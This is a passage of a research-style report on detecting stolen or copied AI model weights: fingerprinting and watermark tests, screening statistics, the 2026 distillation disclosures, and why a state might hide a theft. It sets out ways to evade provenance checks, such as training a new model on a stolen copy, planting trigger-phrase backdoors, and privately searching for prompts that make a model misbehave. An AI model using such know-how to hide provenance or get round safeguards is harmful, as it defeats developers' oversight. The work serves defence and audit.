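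That is much worse than the result Nasery and colleagues reported. The difference may be partly because they counted how many pairs survived, while Gloaguen and colleagues checked whether enough had survived to pass a threshold, and also used other models and training data. But the results for Instructional Fingerprinting conflict too. In the *DNF* (2026) experiments, it passed every time after fine-tuning, while a scheme based on natural-sounding questions dropped to zero.

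*Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reported that most of its marked models kept their marks after fine-tuning on general instructions or medical conversations. The mark in *ForgetMark* (2026) faded as small rounds of fine-tuning added up. Published survival rates may not carry over to other models, so a developer who wants to know how long a mark will last has to test it on its own model.

Quantisation does less damage. In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, all three kinds of mark survived storage at 8 bits per weight. At 4 bits, the French watermark and the meaningless strings survived on all three models, but Nasery and colleagues' pairs became unreliable on two of them. The marks in *Prompt2Fingerprint* also worked after quantisation.

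Merging blends the weights of two models with the same design, for instance by averaging them. It is a popular way to combine skills, and it dilutes a mark that only one of the models carries. *KinGuard* (2026) taught Llama 2 a body of planted knowledge instead of fixed answers, then merged it with a mathematics model by four methods. It detected the mark almost every time, whatever the proportions of the blend, while two older secret-question schemes quickly failed. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes a coded pattern spread over many answers. The pattern survived four merging methods in three model families, even though the marked model supplied only 40 per cent of the blend.

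The newest mark did best in most of these comparisons, but its designers ran the tests. The results show that some marks can survive ordinary fine-tuning, quantisation and merging, though they are weaker evidence about which mark is best.

### Comparing the weights themselves

A developer can use a model's weights as a fingerprint even after they have leaked or been stolen, when it is too late to add a watermark. This works because two training runs that start from different random numbers produce different weights, even if the design and the data are the same.

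The obvious method is to match up the weights in the two models and measure how similar they are. This works well for a lightly modified copy. It can fail after pruning, because some of the original weights no longer have a counterpart in the copy. It can also fail if the copy stores its internal units in a different order, which changes the files but not the model's answers.

Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, avoided the problem of order by comparing properties of the weights that reordering leaves unchanged. Their method needs both weight files and runs as follows:

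1. Take the "query" and "key" matrices from the first eight layers of each model. These belong to attention, the part of the model that works out which earlier tokens matter for the next one.
2. In each layer, multiply the two matrices together in two different ways.
3. From one product, compute the 256 largest singular values. These are the amounts by which a matrix stretches inputs in different directions.
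4. From the other product, compute the 256 largest eigenvalues, which measure scaling along directions that the matrix leaves unchanged.
5. Scale each list to a standard length. Eight layers with two lists each give 4,096 numbers per model.
6. Add up the absolute differences between the two models' numbers. If the total is below 24, the suspect counts as a derivative.

The distances for several models derived from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 show how the score grows with the amount of change.

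| Suspect model | Distance |
|---|---|
| Llama 2, quantised to 4 bits | 0.02 |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned on 5 million tokens | 0.85 |
| Code Llama, fine-tuned on 500 billion tokens | 12.7 |
| Llemma, fine-tuned on 700 billion tokens | 12.7 |
| Llama 2, pruned to 1.3 billion parameters | 23.3 |
| Closest unrelated model in the tests of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 | 34.5 |

The method detected all the derivatives in this table and flagged none of the ten unrelated models. But the researchers set the threshold at 24 after seeing the gap, and the pruned model only just fell below it. The method could make errors on a new set of models.

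### Watching the model compute

Someone who has the weight file can also run the model and record what happens inside it. As a text passes through a language model, each layer updates a long list of numbers, the internal state. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, used the pattern of these updates as a fingerprint. They fed 200 short texts to both models and took three measurements at every layer. One was the strength of the update:

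update strength = length of (new state − old state) ÷ length of old state

The other measurements were how much this strength had changed since the previous layer and how far the state had moved from its starting point. The researchers subtracted the average over all 200 texts, so only the differences between texts counted, and then computed how closely the two models' patterns matched. A score of 0.5 or more counted as a positive.

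One evaluation covered 56 models from seven families, including fine-tuned, merged and quantised versions. These gave 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. The evaluation also included five earlier methods, all with the same threshold of 0.5.

| Method | What it compares | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrFP (Tang and colleagues' own) | Updates from layer to layer | 100% | 0% |
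| PCS | Weights, lined up directly | 91.7% | 0% |
| ICS | Combinations of weights that reordering does not affect | 93.9% | 0% |
| REEF | Internal states | 100% | 100% |
| CREF | Internal states, along chosen concepts | 100% | 97.9% |
| AttnDiff | Attention patterns | 100% | 71.4% |

The rates for PCS come from a slightly smaller set, because it could not read the quantised models.

REEF, CREF and AttnDiff detected every related pair, but only because they also flagged most of the unrelated ones. Tang and colleagues traced this to two causes. First, the usual measure of similarity between internal states is unreliable when there are few samples and each state contains many numbers. Two sets of unrelated random numbers scored 0.976 out of 1, and a corrected version of the measure reduced that to 0.001. Second, training on similar material evidently makes unrelated models more alike. Seven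 unrelated models still averaged 0.69 on the corrected measure, and the average fell to 0.46 when the researchers replaced the models' weights with random ones.

A threshold of 0.5 was too low for these methods, and a higher one would make some of them usable. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared methods at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, and REEF found 63.4 per cent of the true copies.

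Tang and colleagues' own method gave average scores of almost 1.00 for fine-tuned copies, 0.91 for pruned ones, 0.88 for quantised ones and 0.81 for merged ones, all well above the 0.25 average for unrelated pairs. Direct comparison of the weights was less reliable after heavy changes. For the model fine-tuned on 700 billion tokens, PCS gave a score of 0.51 and ICS gave 0.02.

Scores for older methods can also vary from paper to paper. Using PCS, Tang and colleagues found a similarity of 0.9996 between Llama 2 and its derivative WizardMath, while *SELF* reprints a figure of 0.025 from earlier work for the same method and models. These scores would lead to opposite conclusions about whether WizardMath was derived from Llama 2, so an investigator should first try a method on models whose history is known.

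### Only asking questions

A company that sells access to a model rarely shares the weights, so an outsider may have only the model's answers to test. Answers carry less information than weights, and the results of query-only tests vary far more than those of tests on the weights.

The method in *Stemma* relies on shared mistakes. A peculiar wrong answer that two models share is better evidence that they are related than a shared correct answer, since good models agree on correct answers. The name comes from the study of manuscripts, where scholars use the variants that copyists passed on to trace which text descends from which.

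The tester starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, and puts them to the source. A question is useful if the source gets it wrong, chooses the same wrong option however the options are ordered, and clearly prefers that option to the others. The tester also gives the questions to an unrelated model and favours those on which it rarely makes the same mistake. The best 40 questions become the fingerprint. The suspect then answers each of them with the options in four different orders, and its score is:

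score = answers that match the source ÷ 160

This selection makes the relative much easier to distinguish from the unrelated model. On the 40 random questions, Qwen-2.5-7B agreed with its relative 32 times and with the unrelated model 21 times. On 40 selected questions, it agreed with the relative 39 times and with the unrelated model 10 times.

*Stemma*, a paper from an Oxford team, tested 56 models in 770 pairs, of which 98 were related. It detected 87.8 per cent of the related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. In a further test that varied the models' standing instructions, role-play, access to documents and randomness settings, the detection rate was 93.5 per cent. The paper assumes throughout that the suspect's operator is not trying to evade the test, and it warns against using a score as the only basis for an accusation.

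*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes LLMPrint, a method that checks whether a suspect model shares the source model's arbitrary preferences between words. Each prompt combines an instruction to output a random word with a string of tokens. A search program adjusts the string until the source slightly prefers one particular word to another. Because the preference is slight, an unrelated model would probably share it only by chance. The source's preferences on 300 such prompts form its fingerprint. The tester sends each prompt to the suspect 100 times, notes which of the two words comes up more often, and counts how many preferences match the source's.

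The threshold comes from models known to be unrelated:

threshold = average match rate + z × standard deviation

If unrelated models matched 55 per cent of the preferences on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the tester chose z = 3, a suspect would need to match 70 per cent.

Hu and colleagues tried this on five source models, with 463 fine-tuned and 230 quantised suspects. Using only the text of the answers, they detected between 81 and 98 per cent of the derivatives, depending on the source and the type of change, with a false-positive rate of at most 1.5 per cent. Most of the copies they missed performed much worse than the source models. The missed copies of one Mistral model, for example, had lost around 20 per cent on standard benchmarks.

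LLMPrint and ZeroPrint both did far worse when the Oxford team tested them. ZeroPrint, a method by Shao and colleagues, measures how a model's answers change when the tester replaces a few words in a question with near-synonyms.

| Method | Detection rate in its designers' test | Detection rate in the *Stemma* test |
|---|---|---|
| Stemma | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| LLMPrint | 81–98% | 7.1% |
| ZeroPrint | 36.6% | 19.4% |

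All the figures are for a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, except that LLMPrint's designers had rates between 0 and 1.5 per cent.

Much of the gap seems to come from prompt formats. In the Oxford test, many sources received plain text while the suspects received the same words in a chat layout, as they would in a real service. When the team used plain text for both, the best rival method reached 81.6 per cent and Stemma 89.8 per cent. An outsider usually can't control the layout a company puts around a user's question, so the lower figures from the test with mixed formats may be closer to what a rival method would achieve in practice.

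Shao and colleagues used a benchmark of 149 models and limited each method to 200 queries per model. ZeroPrint's 36.6 per cent was the best result for any query-only method they tried. On that evidence, a negative result from such a test does little to clear a suspect model, though a positive one deserves attention.

Nearly all of these results come from openly published models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and the largest that Hu and colleagues tried had about 20 billion. The models a state would most want to steal are much larger. The mathematics of watermarks does not depend on model size, but nobody can be sure that the detection rates would hold for these larger models.

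### Testing one suspect and screening a thousand

A test that works well on a single suspect can mislead someone who applies it to many. Suppose a regulator screens 1,000 models, one of which is a true copy, with a test that has a 90 per cent detection rate and a 1 per cent false-positive rate. The regulator can expect 0.9 true positives and about 10 false ones (1 per cent of 999). The chance that any given positive is right is:

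0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 9.99) ≈ 8 per cent

The same test is much more convincing when there is already good reason to suspect copying. If other evidence puts the chance of copying at 50 per cent, a positive result raises it to about 99 per cent, and a negative one lowers it to about 9 per cent.

| Situation | True positives expected | False positives expected | Chance that a positive is right |
|---|---|---|---|
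| One suspect, 50% likely to be a copy | 0.45 | 0.005 | 99% |
| 1,000 suspects, one copy | 0.9 | 10 | 8% |
| The same, with a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 0.9 | 1 | 47% |
| 1,000 suspects, with a second test for every positive | 0.81 | 0.1 | 89% |

The last row assumes that the second test has the same error rates as the first and that their errors are independent. The errors of two query-only tests might not be independent, because an unrelated model trained on much the same text as the source could falsely match on both. A safer second test would be a comparison of weights, if the regulator can get the file.

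A lower false-positive rate also helps, but is hard to establish. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, a tester needs about 3,000 independent trials without a false alarm. Tang and colleagues had none in 672 pairs, but those pairs came from only seven model families, so they count for less than 672 independent trials. The false-positive rate of planted marks is easier to establish because it follows largely from the developer's design. A regulator who screened 1,000 models with the ten secret questions described above would expect about 0.0001 false alarms.

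### What the tester must have

Most of these tests need something from the source's developer. To check for a planted mark, the tester needs the secret questions or the key. *SELF* requires the source's weights, and *Stemma* requires the probabilities that the source gives to each answer. ZeroPrint needs only ordinary answers from both models, so it is the easiest for an outsider to use, but it is one of the less accurate tests. For a closed model, an auditor would therefore usually need the developer's help. The developer could share the 4,096 numbers of a *SELF* fingerprint instead of the weights, but the auditor would need some assurance that the numbers came from the right model.

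Every method also requires a suspect model that outsiders can query or download. People had posted the files for LLaMA, miqu and numbat, and a company that sells a copied model gives its customers access to it. If a state runs stolen weights on its own computers for its own staff, outsiders have no access to the model and cannot use any of these tests.

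## How to tell copied weights from imitation

A positive provenance test does not show why two models are alike. The suspect model may be an unauthorised copy, perhaps fine-tuned since, which is the only explanation here that involves a weight compromise. It may instead be a licensed derivative, built on weights that the original developer sold or published. A rival may also have distilled it from the original model's answers, or trained it independently on web pages that included some of those answers.

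| Evidence | Unauthorised copy | Licensed derivative | Distilled imitation | Independent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Usually the same | Usually the same | Can be any | Can be any |
| Tokeniser | Usually the same | Usually the same | Can be any | Can be any |
| Exact probabilities of rare tokens | Nearly the same until retrained | Nearly the same until retrained | Different | Different |
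| Weights | Match the original's | Match the original's | Don't match | Don't match |
| Records the developer may have | Traces of the copying | A licence or contract | Accounts and queries | None |

### Architecture, tokeniser and probabilities

Weights fit only one architecture, so a copy has the same number of layers and the same dimensions as the original unless its holder has pruned or rebuilt it. Someone distilling the original needs only its text output and can choose any architecture. A different architecture is therefore good evidence against a simple copy, but many developers use published designs, so a shared one is weak evidence of copying. Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma, their method based on shared mistakes, on models that included three groups of Qwen-based models with similar architectures and training recipes but separate origins.

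A shared tokeniser is some evidence of copied weights, but not proof. A language model has a row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, so someone who copies the weights will normally keep the tokeniser too. Someone who trains a new model on the original's answers can use a different one. But developers also reuse published tokenisers, so unrelated models may share one.

The probabilities behind a model's answers are harder to imitate. At each position in a text, a copy gives every possible next token the same probability as the original does, apart from rounding, until someone trains it further. A distiller who sees only text sees one chosen token per position. Estimating a token's probability p with a typical relative error of r takes about this many samples:

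samples ≈ (1 − p) ÷ (p × r²)

Estimating a token probability of 0.001 to within 10 per cent by sampling takes about 100,000 requests for a single position in a single text. No distiller would collect that many samples, so an imitation reproduces the original's usual choices but not the exact probabilities of the unusual ones. A tester would need just as many samples from a service that returns only text, so the comparison is practical only if the service reports probabilities or the tester has the weight file.

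A more exact check is possible if the tester can see the scores from which a model computes its probabilities. In a typical design, the last step multiplies an internal state of, for example, 8,000 numbers by a fixed matrix to get a score for each of 100,000 tokens. Every list of scores is therefore a weighted sum of the matrix's 8,000 columns. A copy has the same columns as the original, so the tester can rebuild its scores by combining lists of scores from the original. This doesn't work for a distilled model, however well it imitates the original's answers, because its columns are different. Fine-tuning a copy can change its columns slightly, which makes the match approximate.

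Comparing weights is the clearest way to tell a copy from an imitation, because training on a model's answers does not reproduce its weights. The comparison can mislead when a model is copied from one model and imitates another. If a company fine-tunes an openly published Llama model on Claude's answers, the resulting model's weights will match Llama's, and only its behaviour will point to Claude.

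Whether the holder had permission is a separate question. For an open model, it depends on the licence. If a developer has never published or licensed a model's weights, nobody else could have obtained them lawfully, so a match would be close to proof of a compromise.

### How provenance tests score distilled models

Zhang and colleagues counted distilled models as relatives of the source, along with fine-tuned, merged and quantised ones, and their detection rate of 87.8 per cent covers all of these together. A high Stemma score is therefore evidence that one model descends from another in some way, but it cannot by itself support a claim that someone took the weights, because a model that learns from another's answers can also learn its mistakes.

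Secret questions with planted answers are better for telling copied weights from imitation. A distilled model would learn a planted answer only if the distiller happened to use that question, which is unlikely if the developer has kept it secret. A suspect that gives many planted answers probably contains the developer's weights. A watermark spread over many ordinary answers, like the pattern in French text, is less useful here because a model trained on those answers may also learn the pattern.

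All of these tests fail if the suspect service secretly passes questions to the original model. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* accused Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, of doing this. According to the report, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period and showed its customers Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, did the same to selected customers who used programming tools such as Claude Code. Someone testing either service while it was relaying their questions could have found a near-perfect match with Claude and wrongly concluded that the company had a copy of Claude's weights. If the company publishes its weights, the tester can avoid this mistake by running them on an isolated machine.

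### The disclosures of 2026

In its first detailed account of distillation, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The September report described further, larger campaigns.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
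| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not given | February |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Not given | February |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not given | February |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 | September |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 | September |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | September |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | September |
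| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | September |

Anthropic identified the companies in February from internet addresses, details attached to the requests, and reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts, some of which shared payment methods, to specific researchers. Details of the Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

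Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. According to Anthropic, each of Alibaba's requests included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and Alibaba used the results to help train its Qwen models.

On 8 September, two days before Anthropic's second report, the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI published a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026) on distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They described distillation as the core of these companies' model development.

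The advisory's timeline for DeepSeek appears to be wrong. The agencies listed Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in early 2025, and neither US model was public until the second half of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models and given the wrong period. The error doesn't undermine the general accusation, which Anthropic's records support for five of the six companies. But it is a reason not to rely on the list for the history of any one model.

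### The replies, and how much the companies gained

None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In July, Moonshot had already rejected suggestions that distillation explained the performance of its Kimi K3 model, NDTV reported in *China Accuses US Of "AI Hegemonism" Amid Row Over Copied Models*.

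In July, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). It also said that many US companies had distilled Chinese models, according to Prothom Alo (*Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*). After the US advisory on distillation, the ministry called the accusations groundless (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The foreign ministry also rejected them, but did not address the allegations against individual companies, as The Next Web pointed out (*China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

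The most specific rebuttal concerned Kimi K3, which US officials said Moonshot had trained on answers from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best generally available model. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quoted a sarcastic reply from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who pointed out that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. Two weeks is too short to train a leading model from scratch. But Fable 5 had also been available before Anthropic withdrew it in June, and it only returned on 1 July. Distilled answers can also be used for fine-tuning, which takes much less time than the main stage of training. Xian's dates make it unlikely that Fable was behind most of K3's ability, but they don't rule out that Moonshot used it late in training.

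Anthropic's own account gives the Fable claim little support. In the overview of the September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic wrote that only one distillation case involved Fable or the more restricted Mythos models. The case it described was Zhipu's abandoned attempt to extract Fable's hacking skills. The vast majority of the requests that Moonshot relayed in ten days went to Opus, a different group of Claude models. The agencies may have had other evidence about Moonshot.

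The companies' gains are harder to establish than how much they took. NSA, CISA and FBI inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was central, but the number of queries measures effort more directly than results. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February disclosure would total 300 million tokens, or 0.003 per cent of a 10-trillion-token training set. That comparison probably understates the value of the exchanges, because a few good worked examples late in training can greatly improve a model. Anthropic reported that distillation brought significant gains in its own research with fewer exchanges than these companies had collected.

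Anthropic has an interest in the answer because it competes with these companies and supports US limits on chip exports to China. In its February post, it argued that the companies' rapid progress was wrongly taken as a sign that the limits had failed. The AI experts whom Shen quoted said US officials had not justified their claims about K3, and some credited Moonshot's technical innovations. They also argued that a model's output is not copyrighted, which affects whether distillation is theft but not whether it happened. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled data and compare the results, but only the accused companies could do that with their own data and methods.

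### Records that a private copy does not leave

A distiller has to keep querying the developer's model, and each query passes through the developer's computers. According to Just Security, a US law and policy journal, Microsoft researchers noticed people allegedly connected with DeepSeek drawing large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024.

Such records do not always identify the right company. Many requests from China pass through resellers known as transfer stations, which hide where the requests came from. Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, noted that students, professors and independent developers use these services too. Anthropic found that one group of accounts used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A company can also distil a model without sending it any requests. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of other people's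 conversations with Claude. The developer then has a record of each conversation but not of the sale.

Someone with a private copy of the weights can query it any number of times without the developer seeing, so the developer's only chance to record anything is during the theft. A thief could then use the copy to train a new model and release only that one. The new model would have its own weights, so comparing the two sets of weights would show no match. An outsider could not tell the new model from one distilled with bought transcripts.

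Signs of heavy distillation are weak evidence that the distiller does not have the weights. Alibaba ran thousands of fraudulent accounts to extract reasoning from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. With the weights, it could have generated the same material privately, without Anthropic blocking its accounts. But this is little evidence about whether the Chinese state has the weights, because its intelligence services might hold a copy and not share it with Alibaba.

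### What a rival's sudden improvement shows

When a rival's new model is much better than its last one, people may suspect theft. How far the improvement should raise that suspicion depends on how likely it was without theft. If p is the chance of theft before the improvement, a is the chance of such an improvement given theft, and b is the chance of it without theft, then:

chance of theft afterwards = p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

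Suppose, purely for illustration, that an analyst initially puts the chance of theft at 2 per cent and thinks a thief would show such an improvement 80 per cent of the time.

| Chance of the improvement without theft | Chance of theft afterwards |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 1% | 62% |

A rival's improvement is strong evidence of stolen weights only if it would be very surprising without theft, and in 2026 it rarely would be. A rival can distil a better model through that model's public service. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, warned in April that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match US ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Low cost is therefore no better evidence of theft. A rival can also start from an open-weight model (one whose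 developer has published the weights), buy more chips or find better training methods.

Some apparent jumps are steady progress. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described a forecast from early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from roughly 60 per cent to 87 per cent in about a year. The forecast was largely right. It is therefore better to compare a rival's new score with the score it would have reached by continuing its earlier trend than with its old score alone.

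According to Just Security, Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, said that "theft via distillation" was part of the reason for rapid Chinese progress. Query records support his claim that distillation took place. Without such records, an outsider could not tell from the speed of progress whether it came from distillation or good research. Rapid progress is even weaker evidence of stolen weights. A thief might also use the weights in secret and never release a better model, which lowers a in the formula.

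Which of a rival's skills improved can be more informative than how much they improved. Distillers tend to target particular skills, and the campaigns in Anthropic's February post concentrated on reasoning, programming and the use of software tools. A direct copy would match the original on everything, including obscure facts, rare languages and the date its knowledge ends. A rival that suddenly matched the original in all these ways would deserve a closer look, and if its weights were public, the original's developer could compare them directly with its own.

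## Why a state that stole weights would keep them secret

A state that stole weights could keep them away from every test that outsiders can run, and it would probably want to. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A state gains most from stolen weights by using them in private.
2. Publishing the weights would cost it more than it gained.
3. It can run the model on computers that no outsider can query.

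If all three are true, a state could steal a model and benefit from it for years without any public sign. That does not show that any state has done so. The premises fit some states better than others, because a country with few chips and few AI researchers has less to gain from private use.

### What a state gains from private use

A thief who wants to make money from a model has to find customers, which makes the theft easier to notice. States have little reason to sell access to a stolen model. In the blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia could not match OpenAI's prices because it lacks the chips and the scale. Even if the stolen model were better than anything on sale, its original developer could release it too and serve it more cheaply.

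A state would mostly want stolen weights for uses it would hide anyway. Banerjee's examples include mass surveillance and weapons development, using a copy without its safety training. A state could try these through false accounts on the developer's public service, but the service would block some requests and the developer could read the others. An intelligence agency that wanted a model to sort through intercepted messages would be very unlikely to send them to a foreign company.

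Hacking is perhaps the clearest case. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, the company's Astra model can find unknown security flaws and ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. A state with its own copy of such a model could search for flaws without the developer seeing its targets. Secrecy would also keep the flaws useful for longer, because defenders who knew a hostile state had the model would hurry to find and fix the same flaws.

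A state could also use its copy to study a model that its rivals rely on. It could privately try millions of prompts to find the few that make the model misbehave, then use only those against the real service.

### What publishing would cost

A state that published stolen weights would give the model to all its other rivals. Banerjee adds that the state would suffer diplomatically if the world knew it had stolen a leading model from the US. The victim would also tighten its security, so the thief might have only "one chance".

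A state that published stolen weights might not suffer diplomatically. The developer could probably recognise its own model. Some developers plant secret questions as watermarks, and Banerjee similarly suggests training the model to give a hidden response to a trigger phrase. But recognising the model would not identify the thief, and a state that posted the files through an anonymous account could deny involvement.

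Banerjee also thinks security is so hard that thieves would probably get more than one chance. Even so, losing access may be the worst consequence of being discovered, because models go out of date quickly. If a stolen model loses its lead within six months, a state that still has a way in can take the next one, and the one after that. The faster models improve, the more a state loses by alerting the victim. A state therefore has reason not to publish the weights, and also to avoid any use of them that might reveal the theft.

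### Running the model out of sight

Running a terabyte of weights takes about a dozen chips, which a state can put in a government building on a network with no outside connection.

Serving many users takes more chips, but usually far fewer than training did. Two standard approximations show the difference:

computation for training ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

computation for use ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

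Training a model therefore takes as much computation as running it on three times its training data. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, that is 30 trillion. The table shows how long three hypothetical users would take to use that many.

| Use | Tokens per day | Time to match the computation for training |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 analysts, 100,000 tokens each per day | 1 billion | 82 years |
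| 10,000 copies doing research nonstop at 50 tokens per second | 43 billion | 1.9 years |
| 100,000 copies doing the same | 432 billion | 10 weeks |

Real figures would differ, partly because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training. But a large intelligence agency could use a stolen model with a tiny fraction of the computing used to make it. At RAND's 2024 figure of half a cent per thousand tokens, running the model for the 10,000 analysts would cost at most $5,000 a day.

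Speeding up AI research takes more chips. An intelligence service might not own enough to run 100,000 copies of the model, so the state might have to borrow a company's data centre. From outside, the data centre would look like any other that runs AI models, but more people could learn what was running there.

The model's output could also expose the state. If the developer had watermarked the model's answers, propaganda written with the stolen copy might carry the watermark. The watermark would not prove theft, because the state could have generated the text through the developer's public service.

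### How the secret could come out

Each person who knows about a theft might reveal it. If each of them has a chance q of doing so in any year, independently of the others, then:

chance that someone reveals it = 1 − (1 − q)^(people × years)

Suppose each person who knows the secret has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of revealing it in any year. The chance that at least one of them reveals it within five years is about 10 per cent if 20 people know and about 92 per cent if 500 do. A state can limit the number who know by telling most users that the model was developed domestically. Someone who reveals the secret may also tell only a foreign intelligence service, which might keep it too.

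A state that wanted its economy to benefit could pass the weights to a domestic company. A provenance test could expose a fine-tuned copy, so the company would be safer releasing only a new model trained on the stolen model's answers. It could explain any resemblance by claiming to have distilled the model through its public service, as many companies have already been accused of doing.

A state could also sell the weights. Banerjee thinks other states might pay more than $100 million, but doubts the weights would be worth it. He assumes only countries competing to build the most advanced AI would buy. The sale could stay secret, but the seller would depend on the buyer's security and could not stop the buyer from publishing the weights.

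States may also work through contractors, criminal groups or recruited employees, who can keep copies and might post them for money, out of a grudge or because they believe AI models should be free to all. Banerjee considers theft by activists very unlikely unless AI makes attacking much easier than defending. There are signs of a change in that direction. Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 threat report that AI had collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored hackers and individuals. If amateurs become able to steal weights, more of the thieves will have reasons to publish them.

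A state might publish stolen weights on purpose, to embarrass the developer or destroy its business. This would make most sense for a state that could not make much use of the model, had little hope of breaking in again and could plausibly deny the theft. A poor country with skilled hackers might meet all three conditions. China, which has large AI companies and many researchers, would give up much more by publishing. Secrecy is therefore a safer assumption about China than about a state with little AI industry.

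### How much stolen weights are worth

Some people think leading models are less attractive to steal than the argument assumes. Banerjee points out that if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, a stolen model gives its holder only that much of a lead. China has even less need to steal, because its own companies publish many of those open models.

The weights also reveal little about how the developer made the model. They show its architecture, but not the training methods a rival would need to build the next one. However, Banerjee allows that if the developer trained the model on internal documents, a thief might extract research secrets by asking it questions.

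Even the architecture may take work to reconstruct. One commenter in the forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* guessed that getting an unfamiliar model to work from a list of named tensors could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how unusual the design was. But the same commenter thought the problem unrealistic, because a thief who could reach the weights could probably take important parts of the code too.

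Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives another reason to value weights less. Google DeepMind expects AI to speed up research mainly through systems that combine models with a company's working methods, so a thief who took only the weights would get only part of the benefit. This is plausible, though an intruder might also copy the surrounding software.

Whether a few months' advantage matters depends on what the thief wants. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's Meselson Center, told Luisa Rodriguez in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that a theft might put an attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. He was more worried about someone using a model to do something terrible, which a better model a few months later would not prevent.

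The strongest reply concerns models that developers have not released. Banerjee imagines that OpenAI has an internal model that makes AI research five times as fast. In a year, OpenAI would make as much progress as it used to make in five, while a rival without the model would make only one year's progress. A rival with a stolen copy could also make up to five years' progress if it had as many chips and equally good researchers. It would then stop falling behind, but the copy alone would not put it ahead.

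Such a model would be worth stealing even for a country with good open-weight models, because there would be no public service through which to distil it. Developers do keep models of this general kind. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one that Anthropic had trained and did not intend to release. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models for internal use. It also reported signs that its models were getting better at automated research, although that does not mean Model 2 made research anything like five times faster.

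Even after catching up with a rival, a state might hide an earlier theft of weights to keep its access to the rival's network for later sabotage. An intruder who can copy weights may also be able to alter them or disrupt training. Thiergart, who co-leads a group working on the highest level of AI security, argued in the 2025 talk *Security* that the incentive for sabotage grows as countries approach automated AI research, because the loser might never recover.

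If weights are worth less than people suppose, fewer states will risk stealing them. But a state that did steal them would still suffer diplomatic damage and lose its access if it were exposed. The dispute over what weights are worth therefore matters more for how likely a theft is than for whether the thief would keep it secret.

### What states can do, and what developers claim to withstand

States can get into networks in ways that criminals can't. Nevo cited a Chinese regulation that requires any researcher or organisation with a presence in China to report security flaws to the government, which passes them to its hacking units. A capable state can also break into the channels through which researchers report flaws to software makers, giving it a steady supply of new ones. Nevo considered the software and hardware behind AI especially weak, partly because few people audit the built-in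 code of AI chips.

On RAND's scale, security level 4 (SL4) should stop most standard operations by leading state services, and SL5 should stop most of their top-priority ones. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated informally that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of SL4. The December 2026 reports placed OpenAI and Anthropic around or below SL3, which suggests that neither has moved much further up the scale since May 2025.

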